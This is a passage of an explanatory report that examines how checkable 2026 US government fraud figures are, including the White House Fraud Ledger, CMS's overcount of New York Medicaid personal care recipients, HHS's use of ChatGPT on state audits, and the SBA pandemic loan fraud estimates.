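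Thresholds, weights and prompts still in use belong in a separate request. These records are the most likely to cause a dispute over Exemption 7(E), and separating them gives the agency less excuse to delay everything else while that dispute continues. A requester who can pursue only one item should choose the test results. The public would learn more about the $585 million from a random sample of 400 investigated flags than from the code, and releasing the sample would help fraudsters the least.

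## The White House Fraud Ledger: outsiders try to reproduce $245.7 billion

The White House publishes its biggest fraud figures on the Fraud Ledger, a web page it opened on August 6, 2026. The page keeps running totals of the fraud that federal agencies say they have found, stopped and punished. It gives figures for each agency but not the records or calculations behind them.

The ledger belongs to the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud, which Trump created by executive order in March 2026. Vice President JD Vance chairs it. Its job is to advise the president and coordinate work against fraud, waste and abuse in federal benefit programs, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud* (2026).

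### Three totals

Each agency reported three figures to the task force, all counted from January 2025. The White House's *The Fraud Ledger* (2026) defines them this way:

- Fraud uncovered is the total estimated fraud identified "through data analysis."
- Fraud stopped is the money saved per year through administrative actions, such as suspending a provider or changing a rule.
- Fraud enforced is money "recovered through indictments, settlements, and civil monetary penalties."

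The totals have changed since the launch. The news service The Center Square reported the opening figures, the newsletter GovIntegrity recorded the totals again on September 14, and Bureaucracy Times' *The Fraud Ledger's Favorite Verb Is Recovered* (2026) gave the latest figures on December 3.

| | August 6 | September 14 | Late September to December 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | $229.9 billion | $245.7 billion | $260.7 billion |
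| Stopped, per year | $56.4 billion | $62.9 billion | $72 billion |
| Enforced | $55.5 billion | $59.1 billion | $58.9 billion |

The "uncovered" total grew by about $31 billion in under two months and then didn't change for two more. The "enforced" total fell by $200 million in the second half of September. A count of money recovered since a fixed date shouldn't go down unless somebody corrected or removed an earlier entry.

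The White House defines the "uncovered" total as an estimate of suspected fraud and has not published what share of the suspicions investigators have confirmed.

The "stopped" total includes money the government hasn't saved yet. Suppose Medicare suspends a hospice that bills it $2 million a year. At an annual rate, the suspension counts as $2 million saved from the first day. If the hospice proves honest and reopens after three months, Medicare has saved at most $500,000, and it may owe the hospice some of that.

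The definition of "enforced" has a simpler problem. An indictment is an accusation, and it doesn't recover any money.

The three totals also can't be added together, because one scheme can appear in all of them. An agency may estimate the fraud, suspend the company and then help to prosecute its owner.

In September, Vance told a Republican audience that his team had found $250 billion "just since the president made me the fraud czar," according to Political Wire's *White House Claim of $250 Billion in Fraud Questionable* (2026). But the ledger's "uncovered" figure starts counting 14 months before the task force existed. The White House would not tell the Washington Sun, a news outlet that reviewed the ledger, which period was right, according to Raw Story's *D.C. insiders warn White House 'fraud ledger' is full of red flags* (2026).

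### Trying to reproduce one agency's figures

The most careful check was *The White House's New Fraud Ledger Doesn't Add Up* (GovIntegrity, 2026). GovIntegrity had been calling for a public dashboard of fraud losses and recoveries and welcomed this one. The newsletter then tried to reproduce the numbers for the Small Business Administration (SBA), which ran the government's pandemic loan programs for businesses. The ledger listed $122.9 billion in "uncovered" fraud at SBA, half of the $245.7 billion total at the time.

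The newsletter could not find a public explanation of how SBA reached that number, which loans it examined, or what signs it treated as evidence of fraud. The newsletter also found nothing connecting the figure to the estimate of more than $200 billion in pandemic loan fraud that SBA's inspector general published in 2023.

If the $122.9 billion is new, total fraud in the pandemic loans would be more than $320 billion. If it is part of the older estimate, the administration has "uncovered" fraud that the inspector general had already counted. It could also be a new analysis of the same loans, or a mixture of these. GovIntegrity wrote that the number "may be perfectly defensible," but that outsiders could not reproduce it.

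The newsletter came much closer to reproducing SBA's $22.6 billion in "enforced" fraud. On April 24, 2026, SBA had announced that it was sending 562,000 pandemic loans, worth about $22.2 billion, to the Treasury Department for collection. The near match suggests that this transfer makes up about 98% of the figure. The Treasury now has to try to collect the debts, which average about $39,500.

In March 2024 the Biden administration sent the Treasury about $20 billion of similar debt. SBA recovered a little over $1 billion that fiscal year, according to a New York Times review that Bureaucracy Times summarized. At the same rate, the 2026 transfer would bring in about $1.1 billion. This estimate is rough because the 2024 fiscal year ended six months after the referral and collections can go on for years.

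The description of the loans also became more definite with each retelling. In April, by GovIntegrity's account, SBA called them suspected fraudulent or delinquent. A month later the White House's *Trump Administration’s Full-Scale War on Fraud* (2026) called them "fraudulent or delinquent." The ledger called them "fraudulent PPP funds," referring to the Paycheck Protection Program, which made forgivable loans to employers. But a borrower can be delinquent without having committed fraud, as when a restaurant owner borrows honestly and goes bankrupt.

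SBA had flagged the loans as suspicious before Trump returned to office. Referring them was a new step, and GovIntegrity gave the administration credit for it. But the referrals did not uncover new fraud, and they are not themselves recoveries.

### Old cases, pauses and charges

The Washington Sun and the New York Times found that the task force had counted other actions in similar ways. One of the ledger's top ten actions is the capture of four fugitives, but prosecutors had charged three of them in 2019 and 2024, Raw Story reported. The Justice Department's new National Fraud Enforcement Division said it had acted against schemes totaling more than $340 million in its first week. The Times found that most of that total came from sentencings in older cases, including a $250 million scheme in Minnesota that prosecutors had charged in 2022.

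The action at the top of the list is a pause in payments. The federal government pays part of each state's Medicaid costs, and CMS can defer its share of a claim while it decides whether the claim is allowable. CMS deferred $2 billion for California and $500 million for Minnesota. Andy Schneider of Georgetown University, a senior Medicaid official under President Obama, pointed out that a deferral is not documented fraud. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) calls deferrals temporary on its website, and a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's deferral partly because it wasn't final.

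Officials' evidence for such pauses was also thin in places. CMS administrator Mehmet Oz announced a pause of more than $1 billion in July 2026, citing the results of a check on Minnesota's providers and the fast growth of a home care program in California. Cuno-Booth (2026) found in *Oz's Medicaid Fraud Claims About California and Minnesota Lack Context* that he left out important context about both.

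The second item on the list combines a Medicaid "war room" with the decertification of the units that investigate Medicaid fraud in New York and Hawaii. The $60 million listed for New York and the $2 million for Hawaii are federal money the units will no longer receive for fraud investigations. New York's unit has recovered more than $627 million since 2019, according to Raw Story. CMS said the war room had stopped more than $203 million in "potentially improper" payments, which may not be fraud.

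Schneider went through the eleven Medicaid items in the White House's August announcement. Four were withheld funds, totaling $2.8 billion, and five were criminal charges, totaling $676 million.

The page also has a chronology of 25 individual actions, the last dated May 21, whose amounts anyone can add up. It draws on the White House list published on May 26, which also has 25 entries. The dollar amounts in that list total about $32.7 billion. Even if all of it were uncovered fraud, it would explain about an eighth of the $260.7 billion. Most of the sum comes from two entries, the $22 billion in loans and $6.3 billion in contracts that the task force wants to investigate. Every entry with a dollar amount is labeled "flagged / recovered," so readers can't tell from the label whether the government has the money or only suspects that someone stole it.

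HHS reported the other large share of the totals. Bureaucracy Times calculated that SBA and HHS together account for 84% of "uncovered" fraud and 95% of "enforced" fraud. Subtracting SBA's figures leaves HHS with about $96 billion in "uncovered" fraud and $33 billion in "enforced" fraud.

That $33 billion looks too high to be money recovered. It is nearly five times the record $6.8 billion that the whole government won under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2025. The periods differ, and criminal cases also bring in money, but HHS may well have counted amounts that prosecutors only allege. The $14.6 billion in "intended loss" from the June 2025 health care takedown would alone make up over two-fifths of the figure, but nothing published shows whether HHS included it. Outsiders rarely have the records to settle such a question, although New York used its own records to correct a federal claim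 about its Medicaid program.

### The White House's answer

The White House did not explain the inconsistencies to the Sun. A senior official told the paper only that "fraud experts from within the Task Force" had written the method and that agencies had received it. A senior official told the Times that itemizing the totals could compromise current investigations.

The second answer is reasonable for some cases, since a company that found its name and a dollar amount on the page could destroy records before investigators arrived. But it doesn't explain why the task force can't publish its definition of fraud, or how many cases each agency estimated, charged and closed. It also doesn't apply to the SBA referral, which the government had already announced.

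The first answer could help someone trying to get the method. The task force might claim to be outside FOIA, as the DOGE Service does, because it is a White House unit that exists partly to advise the president. But if it sent its method to the agencies, SBA and HHS should have copies, and FOIA covers both. They might withhold the instructions under Exemption 5 as internal advice, but the method behind a published total looks more like a rule the agencies followed than advice.

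Inspectors general could ask for the same instructions without relying on FOIA. Raw Story noted that Trump has fired nearly 20 of them since returning to office.

### The case for keeping it

GovIntegrity, one of the ledger's critics, wants it to become a permanent record for the whole government that outlasts any one administration. Before August 2026, readers had to piece together how much fraud SBA had found, and what it had done about it, from press releases and audits. The ledger puts a definition beside each total and splits the totals by agency. Without that split, nobody could have matched SBA's $22.6 billion to a single referral.

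The headline total is not absurdly large either. GAO estimates that fraud amounts to $233 billion to $521 billion a year. At that rate, it would total $388 billion to $868 billion over the 20 months from January 2025 to September 2026, so a government that looked hard might find $260.7 billion of suspected fraud. But GAO's range rests on older data, and some of the money in the ledger was paid out during the pandemic, so the comparison shows only that the total is possible.

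Linda Miller, a former GAO official, was harsher, telling the Sun that the ledger "appears to be primarily a piece of propaganda." Miller is president of the Program Integrity Alliance, the anti-fraud group that publishes GovIntegrity, so her verdict and the newsletter's are not independent. The two verdicts are compatible, since the ledger could be propaganda now and still be worth fixing.

Two watchdog groups, one of them the National Taxpayers Union, made a related request in a September 1 letter to the task force. POGO's *Preventing Fraud Requires Better Data on Federal Awards* (2026) urges the task force to improve the public tools that already track federal spending. Better award data would let outsiders recompute more of the totals, as GAO did with DOGE's contracts.

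### Did AI produce any of the figures?

Nobody outside the government can tell whether AI helped produce the figures. The White House's definition mentions "data analysis," which could mean a spreadsheet, a rule that compares two lists, a machine-learning model or a chatbot. The definitions don't mention AI, and the reviewers did not trace any agency's figure to an AI model.

SBA, which reported nearly half of the latest total, has not disclosed its method. The inspector general's older estimate used investigators' case files and "advanced data analytics," but that phrase doesn't establish that AI was involved, and SBA may not have used the same approach. HHS has not disclosed its method either, and the methods behind the roughly $42 billion that other agencies reported are also undisclosed. In its May list, the White House credits "enhanced screening" with blocking $60 million in fraudulent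 student loan applications but doesn't describe the screening.

More of the totals may come from AI in the future. On August 24, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) launched the National Fraud Detection Center, a team of agencies led by prosecutors. It looks for the most harmful fraudsters, including groups overseas and those that steal from several federal programs at once. *TIGTA teams with new National Fraud Detection Center* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the inspector general who oversees the IRS is a partner. *Washington Finally Connected the Dots on Fraud Cases Across the Country* (Manney, 2026), an article on the conservative site PJ Media, describes the center as using AI and data shared between agencies.

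The center opened 18 days after the ledger, so it can't have contributed to the first $229.9 billion. There is no public evidence that it has contributed since. It had published no results by December 2, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Fraud Division Arrived Before Its Budget Did* (2026).

If the center starts to feed the ledger, double counting could become more common. Van Zandt (2026), in *Trump Fraud Tracker Inflates Accomplishments With Unverified and Previously Flagged Cases*, noted that the White House gives no detailed method for avoiding counting the same case twice. For example, a gang might use stolen identities to get a $100,000 business loan and to bill Medicare for $400,000. If SBA reports $100,000, HHS reports $400,000, and the Justice Department, which brought the case, reports $500,000, the ledger shows $1 million for a $500,000 crime. Today agencies often find only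 their own part of such a scheme. A center that connects the parts helps investigators, but each connection gives another agency a reason to report the full amount.

Miller welcomed the center in her *Statement on the Creation of the National Fraud Detection Center* (2026) but argued that the government also needs a national system to stop fraudulent payments before they go out.

### What would make a figure checkable

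GovIntegrity asked the government to publish each significant figure's source and method, when the fraud happened, when someone first identified it, and any overlap with earlier estimates. A checker would also need to know what stage each case has reached, what investigators found in any sample they followed up, and what role AI played, including any model and prompt used.

SBA's two figures show how far the public record is from that. The left column covers the $122.9 billion in "uncovered" fraud, and the right covers the referral that makes up most of the "enforced" total.

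| Fact needed | $122.9 billion uncovered | $22.2 billion referred |
|---|---|---|
| Records behind the figure | Not published | 562,000 pandemic loans |
| Method | Not published | Value of the loans referred |
| When the money went out | Not stated | During the pandemic |
| When someone first flagged it | Not stated | Before January 2025 |
| Overlap with earlier estimates | Not stated | Not stated |
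| Stage reached | Estimate | Sent for collection on April 24, 2026 |
| Share confirmed as fraud | Not published | Not published |
| Money received so far | Not published | Not published |
| Role of AI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

A published total also needs a dated list of changes, so readers can find out why "enforced" fraud fell in September. None of this would identify a suspect. Most of the right-hand column is filled in only because SBA issued a press release about the loans in April, before the ledger opened.

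## New York Medicaid: a state corrects a federal fraud figure from its own records

Outsiders could not test most of the Fraud Ledger because federal agencies held the records behind it. New York State was better able to check the federal government's March 2026 accusation that it had lax control over Medicaid fraud, because the evidence came from claims data the state had submitted.

On March 3, CMS (2026) sent Governor Kathy Hochul a letter signed by its administrator, Mehmet Oz. CMS singled out personal care, which is help with activities such as bathing, dressing and preparing meals. It wrote that about 5.1 million New Yorkers had received personal care in the part of 2025 for which it had data, or "nearly three out of every four" of the roughly 6.8 million people on Medicaid in the state. Oz repeated the claim in a video, called that level of use "unheard of" and told New York to "come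 clean about its Medicaid program."

The 5.1 million figure counted people receiving a service, not fraud, and CMS acknowledged that some of the use might be legitimate. But Oz made the figure his most prominent evidence for a fraud investigation and gave the state 30 days to answer dozens of questions.

In a 70-page response on April 3, New York State (2026) put the share at about 6% and accused CMS of conflating growth in the program with fraud. A week later, as Swenson (2026) wrote in *AP report*, CMS conceded that the real number was about 450,000, or between 6% and 7% of enrollees. Its original figure was more than 11 times as large. CMS spokesman Chris Krepich said the agency had misidentified how New York applies billing codes and had since refined its method.

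### Testing five million against known totals

Michael Kinnucan, a health policy analyst at the Fiscal Policy Institute, an Albany think tank, said that anyone familiar with the program would have seen at once that something was wrong, according to WXXI News' *What New York has to say about Dr. Oz's Medicaid fraud allegations*. He thought CMS should have done a "sanity check," which means comparing a claim with known totals and working out what else would have to be true if the claim were correct.

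The simplest check is to compare the figure with enrollment. More than 2 million of the New Yorkers on Medicaid are children, which leaves fewer than 4.7 million adults. If 5.1 million people received personal care, they would include every adult on Medicaid and about 400,000 children. Because people join and leave during the year, the total enrolled at some point is a little higher, but it is still implausible that nearly every adult in the program needed help with washing and dressing.

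The number of aides offers another check on the 5.1 million figure. The largest personal care program in New York is the Consumer Directed Personal Assistance Program (CDPAP), in which patients choose their own paid aides, often friends or relatives. In February, before Oz's letter, the state health commissioner said the program had more than 200,000 patients and more than 260,000 aides, the Miami Herald reported. At that ratio, 5.1 million patients would need about 6.6 million aides, or a third of the state's population. New York had 663,140 home health and personal care aides in 2025, according to federal figures cited in *Testimony of Bill Hammond* (2026).

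The spending on personal care also fits 450,000 recipients better than 5.1 million. CMS put that spending at $44.6 billion from 2023 through part of 2025. The letter's full-year projection for another service implies that CMS had ten months of 2025 data, which makes personal care spending about $15.7 billion a year. Divided among 5.1 million people, that is about $3,100 each, enough for three hours of help a week at the $18.65 minimum wage for home care upstate. With 450,000 recipients, the average is about $35,000, close to the state's own figure of $32,951.

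These tests catch only large errors. If CMS had claimed 500,000 recipients, about 11% too many, the figure would have passed all three.

### From billing codes to people

CMS drew its count from a billing code, T1019, which providers use to charge for 15 minutes of personal care. CMS had 152 million claims under this code, but someone who needs help every day will generate claims all year. To find the number of patients, an analyst has to count each person once over the whole period.

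Kinnucan thinks CMS added up monthly totals instead. Each provider's data lists the "total unique beneficiaries" it served in a month, but most of them are the same people as the month before, so adding the totals counts them repeatedly. Kinnucan's example was a Buffalo organization that served a little over 1,000 people each month in 2024. Adding up six months gives 6,000 people, according to Finger Lakes Public Radio's *Trump administration admits to overestimating New York Medicaid personal care by tenfold* (2026).

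The numbers in Oz's letter support this explanation. If the 2025 data covered ten months, 5.1 million averages 510,000 a month. CMS's count of 14.5 million beneficiaries since the start of 2023, more than twice the number of people on Medicaid, averages about 426,000 a month. Both are close to the corrected figure of 450,000.

CMS has not confirmed that it made this mistake. Krepich blamed billing codes. Misreading a code could put the wrong people in a count, but it would not by itself explain how a program with 6.8 million enrollees was counted as having 14.5 million beneficiaries.

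Kinnucan's institute pointed out the error on March 30, four days before the state replied, according to California Insider. Using a sample of public data, Kinnucan could show that the claim was almost certainly wrong and suggest why. The state could also supply a replacement figure because it had the records.

The public cannot fully check that replacement either. Six percent of 6.7 million is about 402,000, roughly 48,000 fewer than the corrected federal figure. Rounding explains only part of the gap. New York also asked CMS to keep its detailed answers and supporting documents confidential under FOIA, but a public radio station obtained the response.

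There is no evidence that AI produced the five million figure, which CMS attributed to "CMS analyses." Mother Jones' *Trump’s Math Behind Medicaid Fraud Claims Doesn’t Add Up* (2026) has the closest link. It reports that CMS deputy administrator Kimberly Brandt told a House hearing that the agency's "fraud war room" used AI to look for fraud, particularly in home care billing in New York and California. She did not say that AI had counted the patients, and a person using only a spreadsheet could make the mistake Kinnucan described.

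### What else was in dispute

Oz also said in the video that New York had made its screening "more lenient" by letting people qualify for problems such as being "easily distracted." Rebecca Antar of the Legal Aid Society told Swenson that the phrase is not in the requirements and that the state had made them stricter in September 2025. Most applicants now qualify only if they need help with at least three daily activities, or two if they have dementia. Hammond, a critic of the program at the Empire Center, another Albany think tank, agrees that the state began enforcing tighter rules that fall. Krepich replied that Oz was referring to whether the standard was "sufficiently rigorous," which is different from saying the state had loosened it.

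CMS did not withdraw its spending figures, including its statement that New York spends 36% more per Medicaid beneficiary than the national average. Correcting the number of patients makes spending per patient look larger, since the same billions went to far fewer people. Health analysts told Swenson that care costs more in New York and that the state has chosen to provide a lot of it at home.

Hammond sees warning signs of fraud. He told a congressional committee in June that CDPAP's budget had grown from less than $1 billion in 2016 to more than $11 billion in 2024. He also cited a state audit that found no electronic record of the aide's visit for 44% of personal care claims over 26 months. A missing record doesn't prove that the aide stayed away, but it gives investigators a specific claim to check, which the five million figure did not.

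New York's reply also had weaknesses. The state claimed "more than $15 billion in cost savings and recoveries," which combines money it got back with money it says it avoided spending. It gave the period for this total as the past five years on one page and as 2021 to 2024 on the next.

### What happened to the investigation

Krepich said in April that the investigation was continuing. There is no public sign of a result, but the federal government has since acted against New York on other grounds.

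On June 16 the Justice Department sued the state health department, state Medicaid director Amir Bassiri, who had co-signed the April reply, and Public Partnerships, the company that has run CDPAP since 2025. It announced the case in *Department of Justice Files Suit to Stop Ongoing Medicaid Fraud*. The government alleges overbilling and says officials rigged the bidding to award the company its contract. The defendants deny wrongdoing. Two weeks later the HHS inspector general froze federal funding for New York's Medicaid fraud unit until at least September 30, citing too few indictments and convictions, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration suspends funding for New York's Medicaid fraud unit* (2026). In July HHS (2026) deferred more than $1 billion in Medicaid payments, naming California and Minnesota but not New York.

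### ChatGPT reads the states' audits

On May 21, six weeks after CMS admitted its mistake, its parent department, HHS, announced the Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight initiative (AERO). Under AERO, HHS is using ChatGPT and other AI tools to analyze at least five years of single audits from all 50 states. A single audit is the annual audit required of states, local governments, nonprofits and universities that spend at least $1 million a year in federal money.

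The tools look for unfixed problems that auditors have already reported. HHS said that some serious weaknesses in financial controls had lasted five years or more and that hundreds of its grantees had not submitted required audits. It wrote to every governor and state treasurer. Those that don't cooperate could have payments withheld or grants terminated.

This is a sensible job for a language model. In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday, Gustav Chiarello, the HHS official in charge, said that each audit "lands with a thud" and then nobody acts on it. A human auditor wrote each finding, and the law already requires HHS to follow up on it.

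When asked what would protect states from AI mistakes, Chiarello said officials were evaluating public reports, not uncovering new information. Neither he nor the HHS announcement described anyone checking the AI's output. His answer has some merit, because a state accused of ignoring a finding can check its own audit. But a model can misread a public document. It might report a problem as unresolved when the state had fixed it and an auditor had raised a similar one the next year. DOGE's contract tool at the VA took wrong dollar values from documents even though the right ones were on a public website.

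HHS gave states and grantees an email address to contact about their audits, but it announced no procedure for them to see or correct what the AI had flagged before HHS acts. Federal grant rules let recipients object once an agency imposes a penalty. A state could then argue from its audits without seeing the prompt or the model's answer. An article for hospitals in the National Law Review objected that HHS had launched AERO without public comment, so hospitals had no chance to examine the AI's method. It also warned that penalties against a state could affect hospitals uninvolved in the audit problem.

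HHS's overall claims are harder to contest than a finding about one state. To check the claim that states have "consistently failed" to fix serious problems, an outsider would need the list of findings that the AI marked as unresolved, and could then compare a random sample of them with the public audits. HHS's announcement did not include the list.

Chiarello was due to testify in September at a hearing in Arizona about the state's repeated failure to submit its audit on time, according to *HHS Assistant Secretary to Testify on Hobbs’ Administration’s Delinquent Audit* (Rossmann, 2026). Anyone can check whether an audit is late from its date.

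### People without a state's records

New York could answer CMS within a month because, unlike a patient or a small home care company, it had the claims data and a Medicaid inspector general's office with more than 480 staff.

Medicaid patients and providers both have some rights when the government acts against them individually. Patients who lose benefits can ask for a hearing and see the documents that the state will rely on. Providers can send written evidence to challenge a suspension of their Medicaid payments. Care plans, timesheets and bills are worth keeping because they can show that a particular accusation is wrong.

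None of this helps against a claim like "five million," which doesn't identify any patients, so none of them has a case to appeal. But patients can contribute knowledge of how the program works. Todd Vaarwerk, an official at the Buffalo organization in Kinnucan's example, had also received home care through it. He told Finger Lakes Public Radio that he had not quit the organization and rejoined it each month to be "counted again." This explained why adding up the monthly counts was wrong, although he could not have calculated the right total himself.

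Patients and providers can also pool their cases through a legal aid group or trade association, as the Idaho Medicaid patients did in court. That can reveal a pattern, but not what share of all accusations are wrong.

More providers may soon need to defend themselves. Robles (2026) reported in October that CMS hopes to quadruple provider suspensions within six months (*CMS hopes to quadruple provider suspensions over next six months, official says*). New York kept its Medicaid program running while it argued with CMS, but the Los Angeles hospice owner with the 9 out of 10 quality rating closed his hospice after CMS stopped paying him.

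## Pandemic loan fraud: what inspectors general can and cannot verify

New York could correct CMS because the state had its own copy of the records. An inspector general has similar access inside a federal agency and can contradict the agency in public. In June 2023, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), Hannibal "Mike" Ware, estimated that SBA had paid out more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent pandemic loans. SBA's own estimate, published the same month, was $36 billion.

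Almost all the money went through two programs. The Paycheck Protection Program provided $792 billion in loans, which the government forgave if employers spent them on wages and other approved costs. Banks and other lenders took the applications. SBA ran the COVID-19 disaster loan program, which paid out about $405 billion in low-interest loans and small grants. In 2020 Congress restricted SBA from checking disaster loan applications against tax records. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) found that by the time SBA had all its fraud controls running, it had approved about 66% of the Paycheck Protection Program money and paid out about 55% of the disaster loan program money.

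### From flags to dollars

Ware's office looked for loans with warning signs. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, these included hotline complaints, defaults, paycheck loans whose borrowers never asked for forgiveness, and hold codes, which are flags that SBA or a lender had put on the file. Investigators also used link analysis, which finds supposedly separate borrowers who share details such as a phone number or bank account. Mondaq describes the methods as rule-based, so the $200 billion figure probably didn't come from AI.

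When a dozen businesses receive loans through one bank account, that needs explaining. Default is a much weaker sign of fraud, because many honest restaurants defaulted on their loans.

The flagged loans made up 21% of all those SBA paid out. The Washington Times (2023) reported a total of 22.1 million loans and grants, so Ware's office had flagged about 4.6 million. SBA paid out $200 billion on them, nearly double the office's earlier estimates combined, which Fortune (2023) reported as $86 billion for disaster loans and $20 billion for paycheck loans.

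SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) reports that more than 100 automated rules flagged 6.7 million applications. SBA counted over $400 billion in applications, loans and grants with some sign of fraud. It called these "potentially fraudulent" and compared the screening to an airport metal detector, which often goes off for something harmless. Staff then reviewed files and sorted them into false alarms and "likely fraudulent" cases, which SBA sent to the inspector general. The "likely fraudulent" total was much smaller. Under SBA's definitions, only a criminal investigation could confirm fraud.

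Staff had completed 3.4 million reviews by then, some of them random audits, so a person had looked at no more than about half of the flagged applications. SBA projected the results for the files still awaiting review. It expected to judge 223,000 of the 3.7 million flagged paycheck loans, or 6%, likely fraudulent.

| | Inspector general | SBA |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimate counts | Loans with signs of fraud | Flagged loans that SBA judged, or expected to judge, likely fraudulent |
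| Paycheck loans | $64 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Disaster loans and grants | About $136 billion | $28 billion |
| Two smaller relief programs | Not covered | $0.3 billion |
| Total | Over $200 billion | $36 billion |
| Share of loans and grants | 21% | About 3% |

Ware's office had published the total value of the loans it flagged, while SBA published the value left after human review. If SBA was right, and all the cases it found were also among the loans Ware's office flagged, 18% of the $200 billion was fraud. That is close to the 15.4% precision of the model in the hypothetical benefits agency example.

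### Which estimate holds up better

Bailey DeVries, a senior SBA official, wrote in comments attached to Ware's report that his approach had "serious flaws that significantly overestimate fraud," Fortune reported. SBA supported this criticism with a second method that did not use the flags. The agency assumed that real borrowers would start to repay their disaster loans and that most people who had invented a business would not.

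By mid-2023 borrowers had made at least one payment on 74% of the disaster loans, and SBA projected that this share would reach 85.6% once every loan came due. Based on past disasters, it assumed that 8.1% would never pay for honest reasons, such as going out of business. That left 6.3%, or about $24 billion, which is close to the $28 billion from the file reviews.

This is the best evidence against Ware's $136 billion estimate for disaster loans. Even if every borrower who never made a payment was a fraudster, fraud would account for 14.4% of the loans, or about $54 billion. But the method misses some fraud, because the owner of a real business who claimed twice its actual revenue might repay on time, and a thief could make one payment to avoid attention. The result also depends on the assumed rate of honest failures. If only 4% of borrowers failed honestly, the estimate would rise from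 $24 billion to $39 billion.

SBA's file reviews were also less reliable than its report suggested. GAO described a borrower who used an invented profit and loss statement to get $346,600 for a nonprofit in December 2021. SBA's system had flagged the application because it couldn't find the necessary tax records. Staff cleared the flags after talking with the applicant, who sent more documents and later pleaded guilty. GAO picked this case from ten that courts had already decided, so it doesn't show how often staff cleared fraudulent applications.

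The inspector general got closer to a rate by drawing a random sample of 176 paycheck loans from 25,634 whose borrowers matched a Treasury list used to catch ineligible payments. His office concluded that SBA had inappropriately cleared 92 of the 176, and estimated from the sample that SBA had forgiven 12,234 such loans, worth over $1.4 billion, without verifying that the borrowers were eligible. Some of those borrowers may have been eligible anyway, and these loans aren't typical of all flagged loans. Still, SBA's reviews failed about half the time on this type of flag, which makes $36 billion look low.

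According to testimony summarized in GAO's *SBA Fraud Risks and Improper Payments* (2025), SBA's independent financial auditor declined to give an opinion on the agency's accounts for fiscal 2024. The auditor also reported serious weaknesses in the pandemic loan controls for the fifth year in a row.

Neither estimate could include fraud that raised no flag. A committee of inspectors general found that SBA had no controls designed to catch forged documents, and forgery was a main method in the paycheck fraud cases that prosecutors brought. Someone who forged payroll records but used their own phone and bank account might not have triggered any of the rules.

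Both offices had something to gain from their numbers. SBA's report, written under President Biden, traced 86% of the likely fraud to the first nine months of the pandemic, before he took office. Ware (2023) told a House committee in July that his office needed enough funding to keep pursuing the cases.

### What the cases and the returned money show

Ware testified that his office's work had led to 1,050 indictments and 553 convictions by June 2023. That is about one indictment for every 4,400 loans it had flagged, although some indictments cover several loans. HSToday, reporting on a GAO study, put the direct losses in 155 concluded cases at about $188 million. Those losses are a thousandth of Ware's estimate and half a percent of SBA's, too small a share to show which estimate was closer. Congress has extended the time limit for charges from five years to ten, so prosecutors can bring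 cases into the early 2030s.

The returned money is also hard to interpret. By mid-2023, banks had returned over $8 billion in disaster loan funds and borrowers another $20 billion. Honest businesses that borrowed in a panic and then found they didn't need the money would have paid it back. But since few thieves return what they took, SBA's $36 billion fraud estimate would be far too low if all of this money was stolen.

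The number of cases SBA sent to the inspector general is uncertain. SBA reported nearly 3 million disaster loan referrals, 2.46 million for applications it had blocked and 520,000 for loans or grants it had paid. The inspector general's staff told GAO that they couldn't use about 2 million of them because these were duplicates, had wrong information or lacked essential details. GAO did not report how many of the unusable referrals were for loans or grants SBA had paid.

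SBA said in 2023 that it had referred 188,000 paycheck loans. In August 2024 its officials told GAO that they had referred about 54,000 with complete case memos and supporting documents.

Investigators could better estimate the amount of fraud by checking a random sample of Ware's 4.6 million flagged loans against bank statements and payroll records. The results would also help in judging the $122.9 billion figure for SBA fraud that the White House listed on its Fraud Ledger in 2026.

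### What inspectors general can demand

An inspector general can legally investigate such a sample. The 1978 law that created these offices gives each inspector general a right to the agency's records and the power to subpoena documents from companies and individuals. The agency's head generally can't stop an audit, except in a few departments, on matters such as national security. Inspectors general publish most of their reports and tell Congress twice a year which recommendations are still open.

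An inspector general checking a claim that rests on AI could get the prompt, the output and the reviewers' notes. The FOIA exemptions that let agencies withhold records from the public don't apply to inspectors general. An inspector general could also subpoena a test that a software vendor ran for itself and never sent to the agency. The public would usually still have to trust the conclusions, because the published report leaves out confidential records.

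Inspectors general can't make an agency act on their findings, and sometimes an agency does less than they ask. Ware's office, the SBA Office of Inspector General, had made 78 recommendations on the pandemic programs by mid-2023. Its *COVID-19 Pandemic EIDL and PPP Loan Fraud Landscape Recommendations Update* (2025) followed up on 39 that were open when the $200 billion estimate came out. After the sample of 176 loans, the office recommended that SBA review the 92 the agency had inappropriately cleared, and it judged SBA's response insufficient.

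Congress has never created an inspector general for the Executive Office of the President, so the US DOGE Service and the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud don't have one. An agency's inspector general can examine what a DOGE team did inside the agency, as the Veterans Affairs inspector general did with contract cuts. SBA's inspector general could ask how SBA calculated the $122.9 billion. But neither could compel the White House to hand over records, because their subpoenas don't apply to other parts of the federal government. GAO can audit the White House, but DOGE did not answer GAO's questions about the savings page.

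### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including Ware and those at Defense, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services. Only two cabinet agencies kept theirs, according to an Associated Press story carried by TribLive. The eight who later sued had each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities."

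The Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress had tightened the rules for such dismissals in 2022, after Trump fired two inspectors general in 2020 and said he had lost confidence in them. The president must now give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed reasons specific to each case, but Trump gave neither notice nor reasons.

In court, the government's lawyers argued that Trump could fire the inspectors general without cause and that the 30-day wait did not bind him. The constitutional argument for this is that inspectors general work in the executive branch, which the president runs and answers for to voters, so Congress may have limited power to protect them from him. The counterargument is that the 2022 law still lets a president fire any inspector general, but requires him to explain why and wait 30 days.

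In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes refused to reinstate Ware and the seven others, although she called it "obvious" that Trump had violated the law, as Law & Crime reported. She wrote that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm and that Trump could give notice and fire them again a month later.

Reyes put off deciding whether they were entitled to any other remedy until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. The Court has since ruled, and in July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare to seek a decision without a trial, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth*.

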